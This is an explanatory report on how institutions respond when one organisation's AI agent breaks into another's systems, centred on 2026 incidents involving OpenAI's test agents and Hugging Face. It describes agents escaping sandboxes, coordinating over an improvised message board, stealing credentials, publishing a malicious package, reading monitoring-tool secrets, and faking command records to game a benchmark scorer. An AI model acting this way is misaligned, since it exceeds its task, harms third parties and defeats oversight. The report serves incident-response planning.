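# Which institutions should respond when one organisation's AI agent attacks another

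## The parties to an incident and the jobs a response involves

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools, such as running programs or sending requests over the internet. It often works for hours without a person approving each step. In a cross-organisation agent incident, an agent run by one organisation enters or damages another organisation's systems. Several such incidents happened in 2026. The most prominent was in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

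Companies have long had plans for intrusions, but these were mostly written with an adversary in mind who hides and can't be contacted. When the intruder is another company's software, an engineer there may be able to switch it off within minutes, or there may be nobody to contact. SANS, a cybersecurity training institute in the United States, now asks companies in a self-assessment whether their response plan covers "who to call, what to request, and what you owe customers" if a vendor's internal test breaches their systems.

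### Parties and possible responders

An incident has up to four parties. The developer trained the model the agent runs on. The operator, often called the "deployer" in US government documents, runs the agent and sets its task. The host is a company whose computers, storage or network the agent uses. The victim is the organisation whose systems or data the agent accesses without permission.

One organisation can have more than one of these roles. OpenAI was both developer and operator in July, while a law firm that builds a research agent on a rented model is only an operator. An agent can also have several hosts, with its program on one company's servers, the model on another's and copied files in a storage account at a third.

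Four institutions could take on some or all of the response. The developer is the newest to the role. Companies such as OpenAI began selling access to large language models over the internet in 2020. Customers send every request to the developer's service, so the developer can record requests and refuse them.

Cloud providers rent out computers and storage, and the large ones have their own response staff. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, has a Customer Incident Response Team. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) listed the team's general manager, Robert Saul, as a speaker for a May workshop on AI incidents.

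A national CERT (computer emergency response team, also called a national CSIRT) is the government body that receives reports of incidents and co-ordinates responses. The first CERT opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988 with US Defense Department money, after the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, crippled thousands of machines on the early internet. Governments later founded their own. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does this work. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported on 3 December that the agency's latest guidance concerns defence against AI-driven attacks.

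An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a membership body through which firms in one industry warn each other of threats. The idea dates back to a 1998 US presidential directive that encouraged the owners of critical infrastructure to pool their warnings. Financial firms founded their ISAC the following year.

### Six jobs

The work of responding comes down to six jobs, roughly in this order:

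1. Detect the intrusion. The victim organisation may notice it first, or the operator may see its own agent straying. Detection can be slow when the agent holds valid credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate, in guidance written with the American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, describes a misused agent whose audit logs look legitimate because it acts under a trusted identity.
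2. Find out whose agent it is. The victim organisation typically starts with network addresses and account names. These tend to lead to a host before they lead to an operator, and they may reveal nothing about which developer's model is involved.
3. Stop it. This covers two different things. Containment means the steps that keep an incident from spreading, such as cutting network access or revoking credentials. Shutdown means ending the agent's running processes, or its access to the model, so that it can no longer act.
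4. Preserve evidence. The victim organisation has traces of what the agent did. The record of what the agent was told to do, and of the model's outputs at each step, sits with the operator or the developer.
5. Warn others. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, separates two activities here: a continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments, and formal notification of a designated authority after a qualifying incident.
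6. Investigate. Somebody has to establish why the agent did what it did, and whether it could happen again.

The jobs don't have to happen in a strict order. A victim organisation can cut a connection long before it knows who is on the other end, and evidence begins to disappear immediately.

These jobs fit imperfectly into the standard American description of incident response. NIST has published guidance on the subject since 1991, according to the chronology in Nelson (2026), *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. The current version, SP 800-61r3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), has six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover ongoing preparation, and Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. Job 1 belongs to Detect and jobs 2 to 5 to Respond. Investigation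 starts under Respond, and its lessons then feed a category called Improvement within Identify. Identify here means an organisation understanding its own risks, not naming an attacker. Recover, which means restoring damaged systems, has no counterpart among the six jobs because each organisation mostly does it on its own machines.

The 2025 revision replaced a four-phase cycle from 2012. Nelson and colleagues write that incidents were fairly rare then and that organisations usually finished responding within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and they advise organisations to share lessons as soon as they have them, even before recovery ends. That advice suits agent incidents well, since an agent that has entered one company's systems may also be in several others.

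SP 800-61r3 is hard to apply to an attack by another organisation's agent because it addresses a single organisation defending itself. It does give outsiders a role. A cloud provider, for example, may spot malicious activity sooner than any one customer because it can compare events across all of them. But it mostly deals with outsiders through contracts, which should set out what each party may do, including whether the provider may switch off a service at once to contain an incident. Likewise, an organisation's response policy should name the roles with authority to "confiscate, disconnect, or shut down technology assets". A victim organisation can grant that authority only over its own assets, not over the servers where somebody else's agent is running, and it may have no contract with the agent's operator or the model's developer.

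### Control incidents, and the difference between source and target

In October 2026 three US agencies gave a name to incidents that begin with the agent's own conduct. The name is "control incident", and it comes from NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices chiefly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. (NSA is the National Security Agency.)

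The text uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI, because President Trump told federal agencies to change the term in an executive order signed on 29 September 2026. SI covers whatever US law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*), so an "SI agent" is an AI agent. Some agencies were still writing AI in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

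The agencies define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures may be explicit or implicit, and they exist to set the scope of the task or maintain human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. A control incident can happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the operator's organisation. A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident "but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

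NIST, NSA and CISA then compare a control incident with the older idea of a cybersecurity incident, which US law defines as an event that, without lawful authority, jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that breaches or threatens to breach law or security policy. The AI system is the source of a control incident, while the target of a cybersecurity incident is a system or information. An agent that breaks into a third party's computers causes both. An agent that moves money or operates machinery without permission causes a control incident even if it compromises no computer.

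A single break-in can therefore be both a control incident for the operator and a cybersecurity incident for the victim organisation. Each has its own staff and plan, and each holds only part of the evidence. Much of the existing work covers only one side. For example, in an abstract for the May workshop, Saul argues that every phase of incident response needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an autonomous agent, but there the agent is the target rather than the attacker.

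At the same workshop, Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026) proposed a similar split for NIST's own work, between incidents in which somebody attacks an AI system (AI as the object) and incidents in which an AI system's misuse or malfunction causes harm (AI as the subject). They planned a separate workstream for each. The question of roles was still open that autumn. NIST's bulletin of 2 November, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists future work including an update to SP 800-61 and a clearer account of the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

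### Four kinds of incident

From inside the victim organisation, an intrusion by an agent may look much the same whoever is behind it. The differences lie at the other end, and four kinds of incident cover most of them:

- (a) A developer's own agent acts uninstructed. Example: during an internal test, an agent leaves its test environment and enters another company's servers.
- (b) A customer's agent, reached through the developer's service, attacks. Example: a state's hackers open several accounts with an AI provider and direct a campaign of intrusions through them.
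- (c) A third party's planted instructions hijack an agent. Example: a firm's email-monitoring agent reads a message with instructions hidden in it, and uses the firm's credentials to enter a supplier's systems.
- (d) An agent runs on an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters are public so that anyone can run it, on machines the developer does not control. Example: a criminal group downloads such a model and runs an attacking agent on rented servers.

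The example for (b) comes from Raunak and Cihon. The example for (c) extends a case in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, where phishing emails lead an agent to download malware. This technique is usually called prompt injection. The example for (d) is hypothetical.

All four are cybersecurity incidents for the victim organisation. Kind (a) is almost by definition a control incident too. Kinds (b) and (d) are control incidents if the agent exceeded its task, but not if the operator ordered the attack. Kind (c) is generally not a control incident, because NIST, NSA and CISA count actions that result from prompt injection as instructed. A developer that planned only for control incidents could therefore have no plan for a hijacked agent, although the harm to the victim would be the same.

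The kind matters most for job 3. An agent needs both a running program and a model to supply its next action, so losing either one shuts it down. Whoever controls the machines can end the program, and whoever runs the model can cut off the agent's access to it.

In kind (a) the developer usually holds both, so it can act as soon as it knows about the incident, without needing anyone else's agreement. It could lose that position in one way, if a copy of the model were running on outside machines, which would be much closer to kind (d). NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy a model's parameters or run a model unmonitored.

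In kind (b), the two are separate. The developer can close the customer's account, after which the agent gets no further instructions from that model. But the developer cannot reach the customer's machines, where programs the agent has already started may keep running. Only the customer or the customer's host can stop those programs, and the customer may be the attacker and have other accounts ready to use.

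The operator of a hijacked agent, kind (c), is normally willing to help because it has been wronged too. It can end the program, and the developer can cut off access, though this interrupts a legitimate customer's business. Neither step removes the planted instructions, and another firm's agent may read the same message an hour later, so stopping one agent achieves little unless someone also warns the other firms.

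In kind (d) the developer cannot stop the agent, because it cannot recall a published model and no request passes through its servers. That leaves the operator and the host, or only the host if the operator is the attacker. If the attacker runs the agent on computers it has taken over, there may be a great many hosts, most of them unaware that they are hosts.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a broader study of agents working across company boundaries, reached a compatible result. The report, written for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The available controls, and who can use them, depend on the type of system, and the deploying organisation can use fewer of them at each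 step from the first type to the third. The study covers failures between interacting agents where an organisation governs at least one of them, so its finding applies to break-ins only by analogy. The analogy is weakest for kind (d), where the operator may be a criminal who has agreed to no rules.

In all four cases, the victim organisation can contain the intrusion on its own systems by closing connections and revoking the credentials the agent has used. Someone else has to shut down the agent, and the victim does not know whom to ask until it knows which kind of incident it has.

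## How the OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta incidents of 2026 were handled

Hugging Face cut an intruder off from its servers on 13 July 2026 and learned a week later that the intruder was a group of agents OpenAI had been testing. This was an incident of kind (a), in principle the easiest to stop because the developer runs both the agents and the model. But OpenAI did not know that its agents had got into Hugging Face's servers.

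The Hugging Face incident, which involved OpenAI's agents, is the best documented of four in 2026 in which a large AI company's agents entered other organisations' systems. The other three involved Anthropic, Google and Meta. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and most of the times below come from its timeline. All times are in UTC. Hugging Face, the victim, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and a longer technical timeline on 27 July. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the agents' behaviour from inside OpenAI.

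### Warning signs in May and June

In the spring OpenAI was training and testing models in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents could still fetch software packages from an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a request for it on that server. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned.

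By 26 May OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet through the server. The same day, other agents went through an approved web cache and set up a repository and a relay on Hugging Face, using Hugging Face access tokens whose owners had left them exposed online. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity is connected to the July intrusion, but it does not mention telling Hugging Face at the time that its agents were using the platform with strangers' credentials.

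An internal OpenAI team noticed part of this around 26 May, when it saw an agent using the message board, along with several instances of internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI does not describe any response.

A month later, on 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and incident responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. They also found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons. Agents had obtained administrator rights on the server the evening before, and they kept using those rights until 4 July.

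### The partial shutdown of 5 July

Responders returned after agent traffic crashed the server late on 4 July. During the recovery on 5 July, staff found an administrator account and other changes that nobody had authorised. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog that day and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

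In the terms that NIST, NSA and CISA introduced in October, OpenAI had dealt with a cybersecurity incident but left a control incident unresolved. It repaired the compromised server but resumed using the models that caused the incident, which had spent weeks taking uninstructed actions. One of them, an unreleased research model, was in training while agents could use the message board and the route to the internet.

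OpenAI did not respond sooner partly because information did not reach its leaders. On-call responders identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detection and response were still unaware of it in early July and did not see the significance of the agents' communication. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

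### The compromise of 11–13 July

Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, and had a new message board by that afternoon.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Roughly 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

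On 10 July an agent found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and shared them on the board. At 16:07 on Saturday 11 July an agent ran the first command on Hugging Face's production servers. Within 13 hours agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They then copied private code and collected more credentials until Hugging Face cut them off on Monday.

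Nobody at OpenAI tried to end the attack. METR found that a large share of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine. Hugging Face's action on 13 July ended what remained of the attack.

OpenAI now monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour much more widely than it did in July. It says this system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This suggests that there were detectable signs, but OpenAI did the check itself on a case it already understood, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system would handle an unfamiliar one.

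### Hugging Face responds without knowing who attacked it

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort security signals. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also changed its alerting so that a serious signal would page someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

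Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct events from a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Safeguards meant to stop attackers had therefore hindered a victim, while OpenAI's agents were running with many such safeguards switched off.

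Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous system was behind the attack but not which model powered it. It said the model could be either a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one, which correspond to kinds (b) and (d). It did not raise the possibility that a developer's own test had escaped.

The company also reported the intrusion to law enforcement agencies, which it did not name.

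OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data. For the next three days, each company had information the other needed to explain the intrusion, but neither had reason to ask for it.

### Discovery on 20 July and the staged shutdown

OpenAI discovered its role through a separate problem. On Sunday 19 July, agents, some of them running on a different unreleased model, were breaking into more of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity at 12:03, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took full control of a host machine and read 956 entries in OpenAI's store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

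The link to Hugging Face emerged the next day, when OpenAI contacted the company about stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. OpenAI blocked all ExploitGym runs, cut the research environment's outgoing connections and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. It publicly disclosed its responsibility on 21 July.

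Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July staff reported that they had stopped every workload using the research model's family, and OpenAI locked down the model files. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the model and its derivatives. Staff then found one more low-traffic version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI had to find every copy, but it needed no one's permission to shut them down, even though part of its research infrastructure ran in a public cloud.

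The table gives the main delays in calendar days, except where a fraction is more informative.

| From | To | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees message board and disallowed internet access (about 26 May) | OpenAI begins stopping the runs for good (19 July) | about 54 |
| Monitoring tool flags scanning (27 June) | OpenAI begins stopping the runs for good (19 July) | 22 |
| Evaluations resume (7 July) | OpenAI begins stopping the runs for good (19 July) | 12 |
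| First command on Hugging Face's systems (11 July) | Hugging Face cuts off access (13 July) | 2 |
| First command on Hugging Face's systems (11 July) | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion (16 July) | 5 |
| First command on Hugging Face's systems (11 July) | OpenAI discovers the link (20 July) | 9 |
| First command on Hugging Face's systems (11 July) | OpenAI discloses its role (21 July) | 10 |
| First command on Hugging Face's systems (11 July) | OpenAI shuts down the last known version of the model (29 July) | 18 |
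| Hugging Face discloses the intrusion (16 July) | OpenAI discovers the link (20 July) | 4 |
| OpenAI's monitoring tool raises the alert (12:03, 19 July) | OpenAI begins stopping the runs (17:37, 19 July) | 0.2 |

Hugging Face's figures fit this timeline. Its second account describes 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). That count starts on 9 July, with activity on outside machines. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later clarified the agents were inside its own infrastructure for about two and a half days.

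The longest delays all came before OpenAI understood what was happening. Once its responders had connected the 19 July alert to ExploitGym, they could act within hours. Faster shutdown tools would have helped that Sunday, but they would not have helped Hugging Face the weekend before, because no one at OpenAI was trying to shut anything down then.

### Who did which job

Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems, but OpenAI did not. The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own infrastructure. If the agents had left that infrastructure alone, it is unclear when OpenAI would have realised it was connected to the attack.

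The two companies identified the agents together by contacting each other directly. Hugging Face could not have identified them from its own logs, at least not in the time it had, and no third party identified them.

The same two companies stopped the agents. Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its side by 13 July, and OpenAI shut the agents down from 19 July onwards. The agents had also used other companies' services, including a customer's program on the cloud platform Modal that served as a base for the attack, but neither main account credits a cloud provider with ending the attack.

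Both companies preserved evidence. Hugging Face had its log of the agents' actions. OpenAI had the server storage it saved on 5 July, a later copy of the message board, and the transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning. Agents had been trying to fool the benchmark's automated scorer, and METR found faked records of commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All the fakes it found were small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Investigators who rely on an agent's own logs should expect this problem again.

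Several organisations issued warnings. Hugging Face advised its users on 16 July to replace their access tokens. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaws in its product. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also promised to "notify service owners directly" about the other services its agents had touched, without naming them publicly. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body and not an ISAC, published its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) for companies' security chiefs on 27 July. The attack had ended two weeks earlier, so the post-mortem could help others prepare for a later incident but not respond to this one.

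No CERT or ISAC appears as a responder in OpenAI's report or Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI lists its lawyers, outside experts and the affected companies among those it worked with, but no government agency. The only CERT with a visible connection to the case is Thailand's. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) only relayed Hugging Face's disclosure as news on 21 July. In November, long after the response had ended, California sued OpenAI over the attack.

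Companies often report to agencies in confidence, so someone may have called CISA despite the public silence. But the silence makes it unlikely that an agency did much to connect Hugging Face's evidence with OpenAI's. Law enforcement had Hugging Face's report at least four days before OpenAI discovered the link. It could not have had a matching report from OpenAI, which did not yet know it had anything to report.

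### What the outside investigators examined

Three outside organisations worked on OpenAI's side of the investigation. OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to validate key findings and help identify changes to its technology, policies and procedures. CrowdStrike was among the experts retained to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers. American companies often have investigators assist their lawyers because this can keep the findings confidential.

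METR's task was to explain the agents' behaviour. Two of its staff did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They agreed seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July: which models took part, what instructions they had, what happened in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark itself contributed.

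The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. They began with about 285 transcripts and finished with about 1,300, which captured most of the relevant activity. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR's main finding is that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's scorer worked, whereas the usual explanation, which OpenAI gives, is that they were trying to steal the answers. According to METR, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of finding one another, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Impossible tasks seem to have prompted this behaviour. By OpenAI's count, no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's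 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

METR acknowledges that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but says that nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where the text notes otherwise. The investigators had too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They caught these agents making mistakes and could not rule out that some of the agents' analysis was deliberately misleading.

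The scope matters more than any of these limits for judging the response. OpenAI and METR agreed to exclude the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Events after 13 July were also out of scope. METR had no mandate to check OpenAI's report and did not see it before publication. The account of the advice on 27 June, the restart on 7 July and the discovery on 20 July therefore relies largely on OpenAI's own statements, though much of it is unflattering to OpenAI, which is some reason to believe it.

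### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Staff saw signs of internet access that day and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day they had identified three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April, at least 85 days before staff identified it.

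All three incidents happened in test environments supplied by Irregular, a company that runs security evaluations for AI developers. Claude was told to break into fictional targets and that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code, and fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One was a security company's malware scanner, and Claude used credentials from it to go further into that company's systems.

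Nobody was watching these runs closely enough to intervene. PyPI's automated defences removed the package, which limited the damage but did not reveal whose agent had published it. In the third incident the model stopped by itself after concluding that its target was real, whereas an older model in the first incident continued even after recognising that the system was real.

Anthropic told Irregular and contacted the three victims on Monday 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. The two victims it reached had not noticed the incidents. Anthropic's account, published on 30 July, mentions no report to a public authority, but says the company was discussing an independent review with METR.

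Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. That may be right about the cause, but the victims still needed the same things as Hugging Face. They depended even more on Anthropic, because without its review they might never have known about the incidents.

### Google and Meta

Google's incidents took place in May, also in a test run by Irregular. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini models got onto the open web by mistake and broke into three companies' servers, apparently because of a faulty test setup. Gemini reportedly retrieved no information. *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that in one case it got in by guessing passwords.

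The public learned of it from the *Wall Street Journal* in mid-September, at least 100 days later, and Google then confirmed the story. Until then, Google had been one of the few AI developers that had not disclosed a security lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). It is less clear when Google found out, or who told the three companies and when. But Irregular had reason to re-examine its other clients' tests once Anthropic told it, on 27 July, about the problem in Anthropic's own.

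Meta's case involved a single external firm. It remains unclear who noticed the incident, how long that took and whether Meta told an authority, so the case adds little to a comparison.

| Company | When | Who noticed first | Time until the developer knew | Who told the victims | Public authority told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, the victim | 9 days | Hugging Face already knew of the intrusion; OpenAI explained its role on 20 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement; OpenAI mentions no report |
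| Anthropic | From April | Anthropic, in a review of past tests | At least 85 days for the earliest | Anthropic, 3 days after finding the incidents | None mentioned |
| Google | May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | Summer | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### What the incidents have in common

All four companies had built the models involved, which put them in the best position to cut the agents off, but OpenAI and Anthropic, at least, did not use that advantage until long after the break-ins. In the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google incidents, the agents were taking a test of hacking ability in an environment that should have kept them away from real systems. OpenAI and Anthropic also had transcripts of what their agents were doing, but nobody read them in time. The victims had much less information. Of the organisations whose response is known, only Hugging Face noticed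 the intrusion by itself, and it runs a large technical platform with its own security staff.

Warnings reached others mainly through publication. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review, and Anthropic then urged other developers to examine their own tests. A newspaper made Google's incidents widely known. Such warnings depend on companies being willing to publish or journalists finding out. There is no sign in these cases that a public body collected reports and passed them on.

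A warning in the press may also come too late or fail to change what people do. On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK government's AI Security Institute began a cybersecurity test in which it operated the agents itself. Willison's *Incident Report* (2026) quotes the institute's report, which says that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reports that one agent created fake online identities. The institute said that the agents had tried and failed to get into real organisations' systems and that it knew of no harm. It disclosed the incidents on 4 August, a week after the test ended.

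## Finding out whose agent it is and sharing the evidence

By 19 July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI were investigating the same agents without knowing it, because each had records the other lacked.

### What each party's records show

A victim organisation's logs show what an intruder did on its machines, but rarely why. The operator's records show why, because they contain the prompt that set the task and each tool call (a request by the model to run a program or fetch a page). However, they may show little of the damage to the victim.

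| Holder | Typical records | What they can establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim organisation | Network connections, log-ins, commands, changed files | What the agent reached and took | Who ran it and with what instructions |
| Operator | Task prompt, tool calls, the agent's credentials, staff approvals | The agent's instructions and actions | The effect on the victim's systems |
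| Developer | Requests, model outputs, reasoning traces, model version, customer account | Which model and which customer | What the customer's programs did between requests |
| Host | Billing details, traffic records, stored files | Who rents the machine and where its traffic went | Whether the customer or an intruder was using it |

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working out its next step. It is the most direct evidence of whether someone told the agent to take an action, but the victim organisation has no access to it.

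The two sets of records also contain different kinds of information. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a "semantic gap" between low-level events and their meaning. A log may record a click on one region of a web page, but an investigator needs to know that the agent pressed the "approve" button. The operator's transcript is often the quickest way to learn what an event meant.

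A host's records can be misleading. In July, agents worked from inside an application that a Modal customer had left open to anyone. They kept files in a storage account they had entered with leaked credentials, and they used ordinary users' access tokens on Hugging Face. Billing records at all three companies would have pointed to people who had nothing to do with the attack. The agents also sent traffic through short-lived tunnels and public web services, so anyone tracing it would have had to ask several companies in turn.

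### How the two companies made the match on 20 July

OpenAI's technical report describes how its responders got from their own problem to Hugging Face's:

1. After the alert of 19 July, they found that an earlier test run had used a file on an outside storage platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1.
2. The file led them to a single account there. Agents had been using it as a staging area, a place to keep tools and stolen data between steps.
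3. OpenAI preserved the account's files while arranging to take the public copies down. Among them were credentials for Hugging Face.
4. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own break-in.
5. Hugging Face added that the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account had both appeared in its investigation.

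The credentials alone were weak evidence, because another intruder could have found the publicly exposed ones. OpenAI therefore writes that the overlap made a shared incident "possible". The storage account and the hostname were much more specific, and all three together made coincidence unlikely.

OpenAI made contact while cleaning up after its own incident, not to look for a victim, and the match came from an ordinary courtesy between security teams.

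Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July contained no hostnames, addresses or account names. If Hugging Face had already found the hostname and included it in its reply to OpenAI's enquiry the next day, someone at OpenAI could have recognised it up to three days earlier, before agents broke into more of OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July. It is unclear when Hugging Face found the hostname, or whether its owner could be identified from the name.

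Publishing such details shows an attacker what the victim has noticed, and in this case one of them would have exposed a bystander's account. A victim organisation can instead send the details privately to any security team that asks.

### Why Hugging Face used an open-weight model

Before a victim organisation can share anything useful, it has to find the few distinctive details in a very large log. Hugging Face says in its second account that attacking agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*).

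Hugging Face gave its log of more than 17,000 actions to analysis agents. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. They also extracted indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as addresses and file names, that others can use to recognise the same intruder. The disclosure gives no error rate for this work.

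The agents ran on the open-weight model GLM-5.2 because safety filters had blocked the same work on hosted models. Fortune later reported that the hosted models were Anthropic's.

Running the model on its own computers also meant that Hugging Face did not have to send the credentials in the log to anyone. It did not yet know whose model had attacked it, so any outside provider might have turned out to be a party to the incident. Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need it.

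### Contacts, identifiers and logs

Three things could make the match faster, and each has gaps.

The simplest way to report an attack is to write to a contact address. Every block of internet addresses has a registered holder, and the regional registries publish an abuse contact for most of them. Many companies also list a security contact on their websites. A victim that looks up the internet address in its logs will usually reach a hosting company or the owner of a relay, where the message may wait in a queue of spam complaints. Even at the right company, the staff who handle abuse by customers may know nothing about the research division's tests. A developer therefore needs a reporting channel whose staff can search internal test and training runs as well as customer traffic.

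Contact can also fail when the organisation responsible for an agent tries to reach those affected. In July, Anthropic tried to tell three organisations that its models had entered their systems, and its account describes replies from only two.

If an agent carried an identifier, the victim organisation would not have to search for the agent's operator. The main technique is to sign the agent's web traffic. The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key, and the receiving website checks the signature against the published key. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds the secret key. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, published a method for signing web requests in 2024, and OpenAI adopted it for its ChatGPT agent in 2025.

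Signatures work only for traffic that leaves by the intended route, through software that adds them. This rules out many of the agents that matter most:

- An agent that escapes from a developer's test leaves by a route nobody planned. In July the traffic went out through a package server, which had no reason to sign it as an agent's.
- An attacker who rents a model through a developer's service runs the agent's tools on other machines. The developer sees the requests to the model but not the traffic to the victim, so it has nothing to sign.
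- Someone who runs an open-weight model for an attack can simply leave the identifier out.

A hijacked agent is the most likely to carry a signed identifier, because it is usually a legitimate company's agent still running in its normal software. Even then, a program the agent starts may send its own unsigned requests. Identifiers are therefore most useful when the operator is honest and its software still works as intended. A missing signature shows very little, since most ordinary web traffic has none.

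Logs are useful in all of these cases if someone has kept them. Anthropic could trace an incident back to April because it still had the transcripts. Some developers let business customers opt out of having their requests stored, so a developer asked for evidence about such a customer may have none.

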